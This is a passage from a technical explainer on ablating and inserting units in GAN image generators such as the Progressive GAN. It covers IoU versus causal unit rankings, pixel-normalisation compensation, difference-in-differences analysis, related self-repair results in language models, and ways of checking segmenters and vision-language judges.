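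So finding units that affect trees does not require a causal search. The 53.3% is a causal result because it comes from switching units off. It is valid however the experimenter picked the units, though another set of 20 might have done better. For an editing tool, an IoU ranking followed by one measurement of the set's effect may be enough.

An IoU ranking is not enough to establish which units matter most. Removing 20 units chosen by IoU reduced the tree area by 53.3%, but this does not show whether removing 20 units chosen by causal effect would have reduced it more. The figure is a total for all 20 units, so it would be the same if five of them caused the whole reduction. The IoU ranking could also have missed units that affect trees but match them poorly, such as a unit that sets the boundary between land and sky.

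A sensible approach is to rank the units by IoU, measure the ablation curve on fresh images, and then run the causal search if the curve falls slowly or the claim depends on the order of the units.

### Evidence from language models

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) tests whether association predicts the effect of an intervention in language models. It studies features found by sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that rewrite a language model's internal activity as a combination of thousands of features, few of which are active at once. Researchers usually find the features behind a behaviour by measuring how each feature's activity varies with the behaviour across many prompts, then change those features to control the behaviour. This resembles choosing units by IoU and then ablating them.

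The study covered four models (GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B), with one autoencoder at one layer of each, and eleven tasks, such as naming capitals and subtracting two-digit numbers. The main discovery score measures how strongly a feature's activity is associated with the model's confidence in the answer, accounting for features that vary together. The study compared this score with a gradient estimate of the intervention's effect, the same idea as attribution patching.

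Guo and colleagues then steered the models by pushing their internal activity up and down along one feature's direction, and measured the change in confidence per unit of push. They had 28 combinations of model and task with at least two selected features. The table shows in how many of these each method's top-ranked feature had the largest measured response. Choosing at random would be correct in 3.31 cases on average.

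| Size of the push | Discovery score | Gradient estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation of the feature's score | 4 of 28 | 28 of 28 |
| 5 standard deviations | 3 | 19 |
| 10 standard deviations | 3 | 17 |
| The feature's maximum activity | 3 | 16 |
| 5 times the maximum | 2 | 5 |

The discovery score did no better than chance. For a push of one standard deviation, its median rank correlation with the response was 0.151 for GPT-2, 0.026 and 0.054 for the two Gemma models, and 0.200 for Llama. A correlation of 1 would mean the two orders were identical, and 0 would mean they were unrelated.

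These figures may understate how well association works, because its score had already selected the features being ranked. A score can separate the relevant features from thousands of others and still fail to order the ones it selects, much as height helps to pick basketball players but is a poor guide to who is best within a professional team. The perfect result for gradients is also less impressive than it looks, because for a small push the gradient is almost the same quantity as the measured response, and both came from the same prompts.

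A second test avoids both problems. Guo and colleagues selected sets of up to ten features from all the active ones and set them to zero on held-out prompts. This test also had 28 combinations of model and task, though not the same 28. Sets chosen by gradient changed the model's confidence more than sets chosen by simple correlation in all 28 cases, and more than sets chosen by the main discovery score in 23. The average advantage over the discovery score was uncertain, with a 95% interval from −0.18 to 1.44 standard deviations of the model's confidence. On Gemma-2-2B, the discovery score did better than the gradient on average. A good association score can therefore compete with a gradient for choosing a set, even though it orders the members poorly.

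A larger change in a model's internal activity doesn't always mean a larger change in its output. For example, Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Setting the top-ranked of 39 features to zero barely changes this probability, to 0.353, while setting the feature ranked 23rd to zero raises it to 0.403. Yet the first ablation changed the model's internal activity four times as much as the second. The researchers picked this example as an illustration after seeing the overall results.

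They also prove that, for a broad class of networks, association cannot determine the effect of an intervention. In the proof, they change how a network responds in directions that natural inputs never reach. Every natural input still produces the same activity and output, so every association score stays the same, but an intervention in one of those directions has a different effect.

In the Progressive GAN, 512 random numbers determine all 32,768 values at layer4, so only a small fraction of the possible combinations of values arise naturally. Switching off a unit (ablation) will usually produce a combination outside that fraction. IoU uses only the natural combinations, so two generators could have identical images and IoU scores yet respond differently to ablation.

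The experiments, unlike the proof, cover only language models, so the correlations may not hold for image generators. IoU may predict effects better than the scores in this study because it requires a unit to be active in the same part of the image as the object, which is a stricter condition than varying with an answer across prompts. Computing the rank correlation between IoU and measured effects for a generator's units would show whether it does.

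### The same test on different objects

The conference-room test described earlier shows how much the result depends on the object. Bau and colleagues used the causal search to choose the 20 units for each of the five classes.

| Class | What happened with its 20 units off |
|---|---|
| People | Most of the pixels disappeared |
| Curtains | Most of the pixels disappeared |
| Windows | Most of the pixels disappeared |
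| Tables | Smaller and sparser, but rarely gone |
| Chairs | Smaller and sparser, but rarely gone |

One possible reason is that a room without tables and chairs would hardly be a conference room. A simpler one is that 20 units are enough to remove curtains but too few to remove chairs. Extending the ablation curve past 20 units could test the second explanation. If the chair curve is still falling at 20 units, the set was too small, and if it has levelled off, adding the next units on the list will not help.

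IoU seems to be a poor predictor of how easily an object can be removed. In the conference-room generator, one example unit matches tables with an IoU of 0.30 and another matches the lower half of people with an IoU of 0.21, yet ablation removed most of the people and only shrank the tables. This comparison is only suggestive, because the scores are for single units and large objects tend to get higher IoU scores on a coarse grid.

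How easily an object can be removed depends on the scene as well as the object. Bau and colleagues chose 20 window units separately in generators of conference rooms, churches, living rooms, kitchens and bedrooms. Windows were easy to remove from conference rooms but harder to remove from the other scenes. In bedrooms they were as hard to remove as tables and chairs were in conference rooms. In some scenes the windows became smaller or fewer, or were replaced by similar-looking objects such as paintings.

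Poorly matched units do not seem to explain the result for bedrooms. Bau and colleagues show a unit in a bedroom generator that matches windows with an IoU of 0.26, close to the 0.29 of the best unit for beds. A result such as "20 units remove most windows" therefore applies only to the generator tested, and a new generator has to be tested even for an object already studied in another.

### Inserting doors

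For the insertion test, Bau and colleagues set 20 door units to $k$ at single cells of the church generator's layer4. The units and values were the same each time, but the results varied greatly with location. On a building, a door appeared whose size, orientation, material and style suited the building. Doors appeared most readily in plausible places, such as over an existing window or on brick. No door appeared in the sky or on a tree.

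The 2020 article repeated the test on a larger scale. Bau and colleagues turned on door units at each cell of an 8×8 grid in 10,000 images, for a total of 640,000 insertions, and counted the new door pixels. Doors were again easy to add to buildings, especially over windows, and nearly impossible to add to trees or sky. This time the team chose the units by IoU and set them to their IoU thresholds. The pattern therefore does not depend on one way of choosing units or one "on" value, although both tests come from largely the same team and used the same type of generator.

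Bau and colleagues followed the inserted door signal through the later layers to find out what happens to it when no door appears. They measured how much each channel changed, divided this by the channel's usual size, and averaged over the channels in each layer. They plotted insertions with a visible effect separately from the others, on a scale up to 0.08, or 8% of a channel's usual size. The small change at layer4 grew through the following layers and peaked at layer12. By layer14, the effect was larger near buildings than near trees and sky.

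*GAN Dissection* describes this as later layers vetoing the door. Part of the result is unavoidable because the image comes from the last feature maps, so a visible door has to change them more than no door does. The measurements also do not distinguish a layer that cancels the signal from one that fails to amplify it. The paper lists as an open question how the generator suppresses the signal.

The effect of inserting a door can depend on its surroundings without any special mechanism. Suppose a channel in the next layer adds 2 for a door signal and 3 for a wall signal, subtracts 4, and replaces any negative result with zero. Without a door signal, the channel is at zero both on a wall and in the sky. Adding the door signal on a wall gives 2 + 3 − 4 = 1. Adding it in the sky gives 2 − 4 = −2, which becomes zero, so the door signal has no effect on the channel. Real layers combine hundreds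 of channels, but the same kind of sum can produce this dependence.

### Effects that depend on context

An average over all positions hides this pattern. The next table shows the door area that an insertion adds, as a share of the cell, in an invented church generator.

| What the cell shows before insertion | Share of cells | Door area added | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Window | 5% | 40 points | 2.0 points |
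| Wall | 30% | 15 points | 4.5 points |
| Sky | 35% | 0 | 0 |
| Trees | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Grass | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| All cells | 100% | | 6.5 points |

The average of 6.5 points does not describe the effect in any of the five contexts, and it depends on how common each context is. In a generator whose churches fill more of the frame, with windows in 10% of cells and walls in 60%, the same units would have an average effect of 13 points even though they work exactly as before.

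Rankings can change for the same reason. Suppose another set of units adds 24 points of door on walls but nothing over windows. Its average in the first generator is 7.2 points, so it outranks the original set, even though it would be useless for turning windows into doors.

The remedy is to report a conditional effect for each context $b$:

$$\delta_{U \to c \mid b} = \mathbb{E}\big[s_c(x_i) - s_c(x)\ \big|\ \text{the cell shows } b \text{ in } x\big]$$

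Here $x$ is the untouched image, $x_i$ is the image after insertion, and $s_c$ is the door area in the cell. Weighting each conditional effect by the share of cells with that context and summing gives the overall average again. *GAN Dissection* includes a chart of this kind that groups door insertions by the object at the chosen location.

Each cell's context has to come from the unmodified image. If the experimenter grouped cells by what they show after insertion, a wall cell that turned into a door would no longer count as wall. The wall group would then contain mostly cells where the insertion failed, and the effect on walls would look far too small.

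Estimating conditional effects takes more data than estimating an average effect, because each context gets only part of the sample. Inserting at one random cell in each of 1,000 images would put about 50 insertions on windows and 300 on walls. If the effects have a standard deviation of 45 points over windows and 30 over walls, the standard errors are 6.4 and 1.7 points. Stratified sampling solves this problem, as it does for rare classes.

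The effect may be larger over windows because windows tend to be on flat, front-facing walls, rather than because the window itself helps the door appear. The experimenter could test this by ablating the window units first and then inserting the door units at the same cells. If doors still appear as often, the window itself was not necessary.

For removal, it would also help to group images by how much of the frame the trees normally cover. This would show whether the 53.3% loss applies to large and small trees alike, or small trees in the background vanish while a large one in front remains.

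## Why some objects survive ablation and others are replaced

Ablating 20 units removes most of the curtains from a generated conference room but only makes the chairs smaller and sparser. In *Difference-in-Differences*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proposed that this difference arises because an object's effect may be concentrated in a few units or spread thinly over many, and because pixel normalisation amplifies whatever the ablation leaves behind. They tested the idea on a Progressive GAN trained on photographs of conference rooms.

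### Three outcomes

Liu and colleagues ranked the units by average causal effect (ACE) on each class and ablated them from the top down.

| Class | Units ablated | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lights | At most 20 | The lights vanished and the ceiling filled the space |
| Paintings | At most 20 | The paintings vanished, but doors and windows appeared |
| Chairs | 80 | The chairs shrank a little but remained |

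The earlier test left open whether 20 units were too few to remove chairs, and even 80 units proved too few.

### Flat and concentrated effects

For paintings and lights, a few units have a large ACE and the rest have little. For chairs, the distribution of ACE over units is flat, and the high-ACE units account for at most half of the total ACE.

Suppose 200 units each account for 0.5% of the chairs, while 20 units each account for 4.5% of the paintings. If the effects simply add up, ablating the top 20 units for each class removes 90% of the paintings but only 10% of the chairs, and ablating the top 80 chair units removes only 40% of the chairs. So the spread of the effect across many units would explain much of the chairs' resistance to ablation, even in a generator without normalisation. Liu and colleagues argue that normalisation increases this resistance, because the lower-ranked chair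 units become stronger when the top ones are ablated.

Treating a unit's effect as a share of the total assumes that single-unit effects add up to the joint effect. Redundant units, like the pair that produced the lamps earlier, break this assumption. An object with many such backups will have a flat distribution of small effects, so the flatness may result from compensation rather than be a separate cause of it. Normalisation was also active during the single-unit measurements and may already have reduced the effects.

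Comparing two curves would show how much the remaining units compensate for the ablated ones. One curve is the running total of single-unit removal effects in ranked order, and the other is the loss when the same units are ablated together. If the top 80 chair units have single effects that sum to 40% but ablating them together removes only 15%, the remaining units are making up the difference. If the two curves agree, the chairs just depend on many units.

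### How pixel normalisation amplifies what is left

As a formula, the division by the root mean square at one position is:

$$b_j = \frac{a_j}{\beta} \qquad \beta = \sqrt{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} a_i^2 + \epsilon}$$

Here $a_j$ is the value of channel $j$ before the division, $b_j$ is its value afterwards, and $M$ is the number of channels. The constant $\epsilon$ is $10^{-8}$ and only prevents division by zero. Karras and colleagues added this step to stop the values from growing out of control during training.

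If four channels have the values 4, 2, 2 and 0, their root mean square is √(24/4), or 2.45, and dividing by it gives 1.63, 0.82, 0.82 and 0. Setting the first channel to zero lowers the root mean square to √(8/4), or 1.41. The second and third channels then become 1.41 after division, which is 1.73 times larger than before, although the ablation did not change them directly. Liu and colleagues write that the divisor, the coefficient $\beta$, increases after an ablation, but by their own formula it decreases, which is why the remaining channels grow.

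If the ablated units supply a share $q$ of the sum of squares at a position, the others grow by a factor of $1/\sqrt{1-q}$. Twenty of 512 units supply 3.9% of the sum if all are the same size, so ablating them makes the others grow by only 2%. If those 20 units are five times as large as the rest, which is plausible in the middle of a painting, they supply half the sum and the others grow by 42%. The amplification should therefore be strongest where the object was.

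The four-channel example is a simplification, because the rescaling acts in the layers after the ablation. Karras and colleagues apply the division after each 3×3 convolution, so an experimenter who overwrites a unit after this step changes values that have already been divided. The next division comes one layer later, after a convolution has mixed the channels, and its effect depends on how much the ablation shrinks the mixed values.

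Suppose the chairs contribute a pattern of size 4 to the next layer and the rest of the scene contributes a pattern of size 3. If the two patterns do not overlap, their combined size is √(4² + 3²) = 5, and dividing by it reduces the chair pattern to 4/5 = 0.8. Ablating the top 80 units of the flat distribution reduces the chair pattern by 40% before the division, to 2.4. The combined size falls to 3.84, so the chair pattern is 0.62 after the division, only 22% lower than before. The table repeats this calculation for the other sets, using the same pattern sizes for the paintings.

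| Units ablated | Signal lost before the division | Signal lost after the division |
|---|---|---|
| Top 20 for chairs (flat) | 10% | 4% |
| Top 80 for chairs (flat) | 40% | 22% |
| Top 20 for paintings (concentrated) | 90% | 83% |

Division can restore much of a weakened signal but almost none of one that is nearly gone, which fits the account of chairs and paintings. In the last row, the pattern for the rest of the scene also grows, from 0.60 to 0.99, which might be enough to make something else appear.

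### Separating normalisation from ablation

An ordinary ablation changes the units and the divisors at once. To separate their effects, Liu and colleagues used difference-in-differences, a design from economics. They recorded the divisors from an untouched run and from an ablated run, then made the generator use one set or the other in layers 4 to 13, where they expected objects to form. Using each set with both intact and ablated units gives four runs. The figures below are invented and show the percentage of the image that chairs cover.

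| | Units intact | Units ablated | Change due to ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divisors from the untouched run | 10 | 4 | −6 |
| Divisors from the ablated run | 11 | 8 | −3 |

The top left cell is the ordinary image and the bottom right cell is the ordinary ablation. The other two runs never occur naturally. With $u$ for the intact units, $u'$ for the ablated ones, and $\beta$ and $\beta'$ for the two sets of divisors, the double difference is

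$$\Delta Y = [Y(\beta',u') - Y(\beta',u)] - [Y(\beta,u') - Y(\beta,u)]$$

In the example it is −3 − (−6) = 3 points. Ablation removes 6 points of chair with the original divisors but only 3 with the new ones. The same number comes from reading down the columns. The new divisors add 4 points when the units are off and 1 point when they are on, so 3 points depend on the combination. (One line of the published derivation reverses the sign, so anyone repeating the calculation should use the form above.)

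The published result is a picture, not a percentage, so it shows which objects appear or vanish. Ablating the painting units with the divisors held at their original values removed the paintings and the wall around them, leaving a yellow background. With the divisors held at their post-ablation values, the same ablation replaced the paintings with wall and added doors to what had been bare wall. Liu and colleagues conclude that pixel normalisation fills in the area that the ablation empties. The ablation seems to fail when normalisation fills the area with the same class, as with chairs, and unwanted objects appear when it fills the area with another class.

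This is good evidence that the divisors matter in that image, but weaker evidence for a general mechanism, because the double differences are annotated examples from one model and one dataset, not averages over many latent vectors. Repeating the four runs on 1,000 latent vectors and measuring the area of each class would take only 4,000 generator runs, plus the segmentation.

Another possible explanation for the yellow background is that the later layers fail to draw a wall because all the values reaching them are too weak. In the four-channel example, the ablated values with the original divisor are 0, 0.82, 0.82 and 0, whose root mean square is 0.58, but the later layers have only ever received values with a root mean square of 1. On this explanation, normalisation would only keep the values in a range where the later layers work, without itself adding anything. The intact units with the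 new divisor have the reverse problem, with a root mean square of 1.73.

Liu and colleagues also assume that the outcome is a sum of two parts:

$$Y(\beta,u) = \varphi(\beta,u) + \theta(u)$$

where $\varphi$ is the effect of normalisation and $\theta$ is the effect of everything else. Since $\theta$ does not depend on the divisors, it cancels in the double difference, and they take the remainder to be the effect of normalisation alone. But a generator has no such separate parts, because the output of each division passes through further convolutions and non-linear functions. The equation also holds for any network if $\varphi$ is allowed to include everything. The double difference does measure how far the effect of ablation depends on the divisors, but that dependence includes the response of all the later layers.

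### The same effect in language models

Later studies of language models have measured this kind of compensation on a larger scale. These models keep a running sum of their components' outputs and divide it by a measure of its size before computing a score for each possible next word. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, derived what happens to the correct word's score when they ablate an attention head in the last layer and no other component responds:

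$$\Delta\ell = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\ell + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta h$$

Here $\ell$ is the original score, $\Delta h$ is the change in the head's own contribution, and $S$ and $S'$ are the divisors before and after. Suppose the score is 15, the head contributed 0.5 to it, and the divisor falls so that $S/S'$ is 1.02. The change is 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5, or −0.21. The 2% rescaling offsets more than half of the loss of the head's contribution because it amplifies the whole score.

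The paper examines one head in the last layer of the small model Pythia-160M, using the 2% of words to which the head contributed most. The divisor fell in 100% of these cases after zero ablation, 98.75% after mean ablation and 90.66% after resampling. Across many layers and models, the paper estimates that rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct contribution, but offers this figure only as a rough indication. It suggests either freezing the divisor during ablation or avoiding zero ablation, which changes the size of the sum most.

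Both precautions can be used in an image generator. In the four-channel example, setting the first channel to 2 instead of 0 lowers the divisor only to 1.73, so the other channels grow by 41% instead of 73%. Reporting the chair area both with recomputed divisors and with frozen ones would show how much of the result depends on rescaling, as long as the images made with frozen divisors still look like rooms.

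Rescaling accounted for only part of the compensation. Rushing and Nanda also found neurons that normally cancel some of a head's output. If a head adds 1 to a score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, and the score falls by only 0.3.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that this kind of opposition is the main cause. The researchers had four language models judge whether statements were true, and found one or two neurons in each model that carried about half of the effect on the verdict. They then weakened or reversed the signal in these neurons by measured amounts. Of 81 later components, 52 already opposed the signal before it was changed, and their opposition weakened in proportion to it. A component that seems to switch on as a backup may therefore be opposing the signal less.

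Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the compensation in the examples Ahmad and colleagues audited. Their experiment replaced the neurons' values with those from an opposite statement, which need not shrink the running sum, so the figure is not evidence against Liu and colleagues. Ahmad and colleagues say that deletion does tend to shrink the sum, and that studies using deletion have to control for rescaling.

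Some units in a generator could also suppress the effects of others in this way. Suppose a channel that leads to doors receives 3 from the door units and −2.5 from the painting units. Its total is 0.5 with the painting units on and 3 with them off, so turning them off may make a door appear without any rescaling. If this is how doors appear, they should still appear when the divisors are frozen. They did not in the conference room example, which favours rescaling as the explanation, but the later layers in that example were also receiving abnormally weak values.

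In a Progressive GAN, ablation at one layer can have side effects that later layers need to correct. *Automatic Correction of Internal Units in Generative Neural Networks* (2021) describes church scenes with a stain in the picture. Ablating more units made the stain smaller but also degraded the trees and the church. As a remedy, the paper proposes adjusting units in several successive layers instead of one. This does not test pixel normalisation, but it is a reason to follow an ablation through the later layers before explaining its result.

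### Which object fills the gap

Some object or surface has to fill the space, since the generator gives every pixel a colour. Pixel normalisation cannot determine which one by itself, because it multiplies all the channels at a position by the same number, so equal wall and door signals stay equal. What appears must depend on the signals already there and on how the later layers respond to them. For example, a later channel might subtract 1 from the door signal and replace negative results with zero. A door signal of 0.82 would then have no effect, but one of 1.41 would.

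Liu and colleagues explain which class replaces an ablated object by ranking the classes at a position by the sum of the units' effects on each class. At the point they examined, paintings ranked first, but windows, curtains and doors also had large effects. After the ablation, the effect for paintings fell and the effect for walls rose, so wall replaced the painting. Curtains, doors and windows then had the largest effects, and they appeared in the area around the point. Lights follow the same rule. On this account, removing a light looks clean because the next class in the ranking is the ceiling that already surrounds it, so the replacement isn't noticeable.

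The same idea would explain two earlier results from Bau and colleagues. Paintings replaced ablated windows, the reverse of what happened here, which suggests that the two classes are almost equally likely on the same stretch of wall. Buildings appeared behind ablated trees, presumably because they were the next most likely thing there.

However, a ranking computed after the ablation is close to a restatement of the result. If the units now have a large effect on doors at some position, a door is to be expected there. A real test would use only the ranking from the untouched image. The experimenter would record the second-ranked class at each of several thousand painting cells, ablate the painting units, and count how often that class appears. The experimenter should then compare the ranking with a simple guess, such as whatever class borders the painting. Since most paintings hang on walls,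 guessing "wall" every time could score well, and the ranking would have to beat that score, particularly where a door or window appears.

The count should also separate doors that replace paintings from doors that appear elsewhere. In the published example, doors appeared where the wall had been bare. A table of each pixel's class before and after the ablation would show both kinds of change.

### Do conference rooms need chairs?

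Bau and colleagues suggested instead that an object is harder to remove when the generator has learned fewer alternatives to drawing it. In their view, it has learned no alternative to drawing chairs in a conference room because chairs define the room. They also note that modern building codes require windows in bedrooms, which would explain why windows were harder to remove from bedrooms than from conference rooms.

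They offer this as a hypothesis, but lights fit it poorly. Ceiling lights seem almost as typical of conference rooms as chairs, yet ablating about 20 units removes them. Counting how many training photographs show each class would make the hypothesis easier to test.

The two explanations can also both be true, because one concerns the training data and the other the computation. If nearly every photograph has chairs, training puts little pressure on the generator to develop a few units that switch chairs on and off. Information about chairs could then spread over hundreds of units, which would produce the flat distribution that Liu and colleagues found. Normalisation would make up for the loss of any 80 of those units.

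Separating them requires changing the normalisation and the photographs independently.

| New generator | Prediction if rescaling protects the chairs | Prediction if lack of choice protects them |
|---|---|---|
| Same photographs, no pixel normalisation | Ablation removes many more chairs | Chairs remain |
| Half the photographs without chairs, normalisation kept | Chairs remain if their distribution stays flat | Ablation removes the chairs |

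In the second row, the distribution for chairs might become concentrated as chairs become easier to remove. That would support the combined explanation, that the lack of choice causes the flat distribution.

A generator can be trained without pixel normalisation. Karras and colleagues did this for bedroom images at 128×128 pixels. The distance between the statistics of generated and real images was 4.02 without normalisation and 4.01 with it, so the images were about equally good by this measure. But pixel normalisation also affects what the units learn. Bau and colleagues found that adding it increased the number of units matching some class by 19%. Each new generator therefore needs its own ranking of units, and several training runs with and without normalisation would show how much the results vary by chance.

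An easier first test could ablate the window units in the existing generators of bedrooms and conference rooms, once with the divisors free to change and once with them frozen. If freezing makes windows as easy to remove from bedrooms as from conference rooms, rescaling explains the difference. If bedroom windows remain, the generator must have another way of producing them.

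## Checking the segmenter and damage to the rest of the image

All these effects are changes in a segmenter's labels, which can be wrong. If ablating 20 units halves the number of chair pixels, the ablation may have removed half of the chairs, distorted chairs until the segmenter no longer recognised them, or altered them just enough to change their label to "armchair".

### How segmenter errors enter the effect

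A segmenter has a miss rate $m$, the share of an object's pixels that it fails to label, and a false-label rate $f$, the share of other pixels that it wrongly gives the object's label. If the object truly covers a share $A$ of the image, the measured area is

$$\hat A = (1-m)A + f(1-A)$$

If an ablation lowers the true area to $A'$ and the error rates $m$ and $f$ stay the same, the measured effect is $(1-m-f)(A-A')$. The errors shrink the effect of every set of units by the same factor, so the ranking of the sets does not change. With no false labels, the factor also cancels out of the percentage removed.

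The error rates may change, however. In the invented examples below, chairs cover 10% of the untouched images, and the segmenter misses a fifth of the chair pixels.

| What the ablation does | True chair area | Segmenter afterwards | Measured chair area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes half of the chairs | 10% → 5% | Still misses 20% | 8% → 4% |
| Distorts the chairs but removes none | 10% → 10% | Misses 60% | 8% → 4% |
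| Removes every chair | 10% → 0% | Labels 4% of the image "chair" by mistake | 8% → 4% |

The measured removal is 50% in all three cases, while the true removal is 50%, 0% and 100%. Generating more images would not fix this, because the error comes from the segmenter. A less accurate segmenter whose errors stay constant is safer here than a more accurate one whose errors change when units are switched off.

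### How well the original segmenter worked

Bau and colleagues (2020) report that the segmenter's mean IoU is 23.4% on objects, 28.8% on parts of objects and 54.2% on materials. This IoU compares the segmenter's masks with reference labels, not with the activity of units. A mask the same size as the object would score about 23.5% if it covered 38% of the object. The mean gives rare classes as much weight as common ones, so the figure for common classes such as sofas or walls is probably higher. An experimenter should therefore look up the accuracy for the class under study.

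*GAN Dissection* also compared the automatic labels of units with human ones. Online workers saw the regions where each of the 512 units at layer4 of a living-room generator was most active, and described them in a word or two. For 201 units, at least half of the descriptions agreed on one word. The automatic method gave 154 of these units a confident label, meaning an IoU above 0.05. Most raters judged 149 of the 154 labels accurate. The other five failed because people saw only the 20 images in which a unit was most active, while the method used 1,000. One unit looked like a sofa unit in its top 20 images but was mostly active on ceilings in the larger sample.

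This is good evidence that the method names units correctly, but weaker evidence for the causal effects, because the workers judged only unmodified images. Differences that don't matter when naming a unit, such as "ottoman" where people wrote "sofa", can also distort a measured effect.

The remaining 47 of the 201 units had no confident automatic label, in some cases because the segmenter has no class for what people saw. One unit, for example, is consistently active on white letterbox bars at the top and bottom of the picture. If ablating it removed every bar, the measurements would show only gains for whichever classes replaced them.

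The segmenter also produces false labels when images are distorted. In bedrooms from WGAN-GP, an older type of GAN, some units seemed to match "sky", "ground" and "building". Bau and colleagues filtered out such units with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a standard measure of how far generated images are from real ones. It passes both sets of images through the classifier Inception and compares the statistics of the resulting features:

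$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of the features, $\Sigma$ is their covariance, and $r$ and $g$ stand for real and generated images. A lower FID is better. The team computed an FID for each unit from the images that activate it most, and ignored units with an FID of 55 or more. This reduced the number of irrelevant labels, though the right threshold depends on the kind of scene. The filter only removes units associated with bad images in the unmodified generator. It does not detect ablations that damage good images, for instance by sending abnormal values to the later layers.

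### A second segmenter

The easiest check is to measure the same pairs of images with another segmenter. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that takes a short phrase such as "striped cat" and returns a mask for every matching object. The model isn't limited to a fixed list of classes, so an experimenter could try "white letterbox bar" as easily as "sofa". It needs about 30 milliseconds per image on an H200 processor, so 1,000 pairs take about a minute.

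SAM 3 computes one score for whether the phrase applies to anything in the image, and multiplies each candidate object's score by it. If an ablation lowers that shared score, all the chairs could fall below the threshold together. *TAG* (2026) reports that SAM 3's errors tend to affect whole objects. It outlines an object well but labels it as a competing class or drops it altogether. Correcting the categories without changing the masks raised the mean IoU on ADE20K by 47.2 percentage points. Surface appearance can also mislead SAM 3. In one example from *From Pixels to Concepts* (2026), it returned a mask for "toy tiger" when shown a toy bird edited to have tiger stripes. An experimenter should therefore also query similar classes, to check whether a missing sofa is now segmented as an armchair.

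Results on generated images depend on how strict the test is. In *Can Text-to-Image Models Draw from the Right Frame of Reference?*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) combined the detector OWL-ViT with SAM 3.1 and located 98.9% of the objects the prompts required. *VIGIL* (2026) counted an image as correct only if every box SAM 3 predicted matched a hand-drawn box and had the right label, and 52 of 97 images met this standard. SAM 3 may therefore be reliable for finding one prominent object but much less reliable for finding every object in a room.

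Detectors can also distort insertion tests by missing objects that are there. Mütze, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?*, pasted generated objects into street scenes and found that detectors missed some of them. The misses depended strongly on the object's location, more than on what the object was. A map of where door units produce doors could therefore partly reflect where the detector is able to detect them.

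### Vision-language models as judges

A vision-language model can say whether an image contains an object, but usually not how many pixels the object covers. *NegT2IBench* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) compared eight such models with human labels on 600 generated images. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, was 74.3 for the best model, 72.0 for a pipeline of specialised detectors, and 65.6 for a single annotator compared with two others. Every model agreed less with the human labels, by up to 18.8 points, when asked "is the bench non-wooden?" instead of whether it was wooden. After an ablation, it is therefore better to ask "Is there a chair?" than "Is the chair gone?".

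Other recent tests on generated images also found high agreement. In *GenOlympiad* (2026), the judge and the human majority agreed on 95.3% of 365 questions. In *UniGenBench++* (2025), they disagreed on 168 of 1,200 items, and borderline visual evidence explained 21.4% of the disagreements. Ablation produces many borderline cases, such as chairs shrunk to a dark smudge. Generated images do not seem inherently harder than real ones. *HalluWord* (2026) found invented content in 56.07% of model responses about real images and 58.04% of those about generated ones.

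None of these tests compares a judge's errors before and after an object disappears. Luo, Guo and colleagues (2026) made that comparison with real photographs in *MissingBench-Verified*. They edited 452 images to remove one essential part of an object, such as a bicycle's handlebar, and asked nine current models whether the part was visible. The last column below shows how much removal each model would have measured, relative to its result on the original images. The correct value is 100%.

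| Instrument | Reports the part in the original | Reports it after removal | Apparent removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 100.0% | 2.4% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best model | 97.1% | 29.9% | 69% |
| MiMo v2.6 Pro, the worst model | 96.2% | 60.4% | 37% |
| OWLv2, a detector | 85.8% | 74.1% | 14% |
| Grounding DINO, a detector | 90.0% | 89.2% | 1% |

These models would have seemed nearly perfect if an experimenter had validated them only on the original images. The rest of the object strongly implied the missing parts, so the bias may be smaller for a painting on a wall, which nothing else in the room requires, but could be large for chairs around a conference table.

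Agreement between two models is also weaker evidence when they tend to make the same errors. All nine models missed the removal in 73 of the 452 images. If their errors were independent, all nine would be expected to miss it in fewer than one image.

### A human look at a random sample

People did far better than any model in that test, so some human checking is worthwhile. The sample has to be random, because hand-picked examples don't show how often removals are clean. Luo and colleagues' procedure is worth copying. Their annotators saw the edited and original images in shuffled order, did not know which were which, and answered the same question about each.

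The experimenter should then compute the segmenter's accuracy separately for untouched and ablated images. *DefaultShift* (2026) applied this design to faster versions of a text-to-image model. Its automatic colour labels were right for 93.3% of clear cases from the reference model and 89.5% of those from one faster version. The interval for this 3.8-point difference ran from −4.6 to 12.0, so 300 images across three models were too few to rule out a substantial drop in accuracy.

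Having people label a sample of the images can also correct the estimate, just as a few real ablations correct gradient estimates. Suppose the segmenter measures an average loss of 4.0 points of chair area over 5,000 latent vectors. For 200 of these vectors, people outline the chairs in the images with and without the ablation, and they find an average loss 1.5 points smaller than the segmenter does. The corrected effect is 2.5 points. If the difference between the two measurements has a standard deviation of 3 points across latent vectors, the correction has a standard error of 0.21 points.

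Each new generator needs a new check against human judgments. In *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) collected 23,226 human annotations to audit an automatic test that uses a detector and the image-text model CLIP. For two early generators, the automatic scores were within about 3 points of the human scores. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, whose images differed from those of the early generators, the same test gave a score of 75.4%, while the human score was 93.1%.

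### Effects on every other class

An ablation that ruins the whole image will also remove the sofas, so losses in other classes should be reported alongside the loss in the target class. Gains in other classes are not a sign of damage, because something has to fill the space where a sofa was.

For each class $j$, let $\ell_j$ be the share of its pixels that have a different label after the ablation. A simple measure of specificity for the target class $c$ is its own loss minus the average loss of the other classes:

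$$\mathrm{Spec}_c = \ell_c - \frac{1}{J-1}\sum_{j\neq c}\ell_j$$

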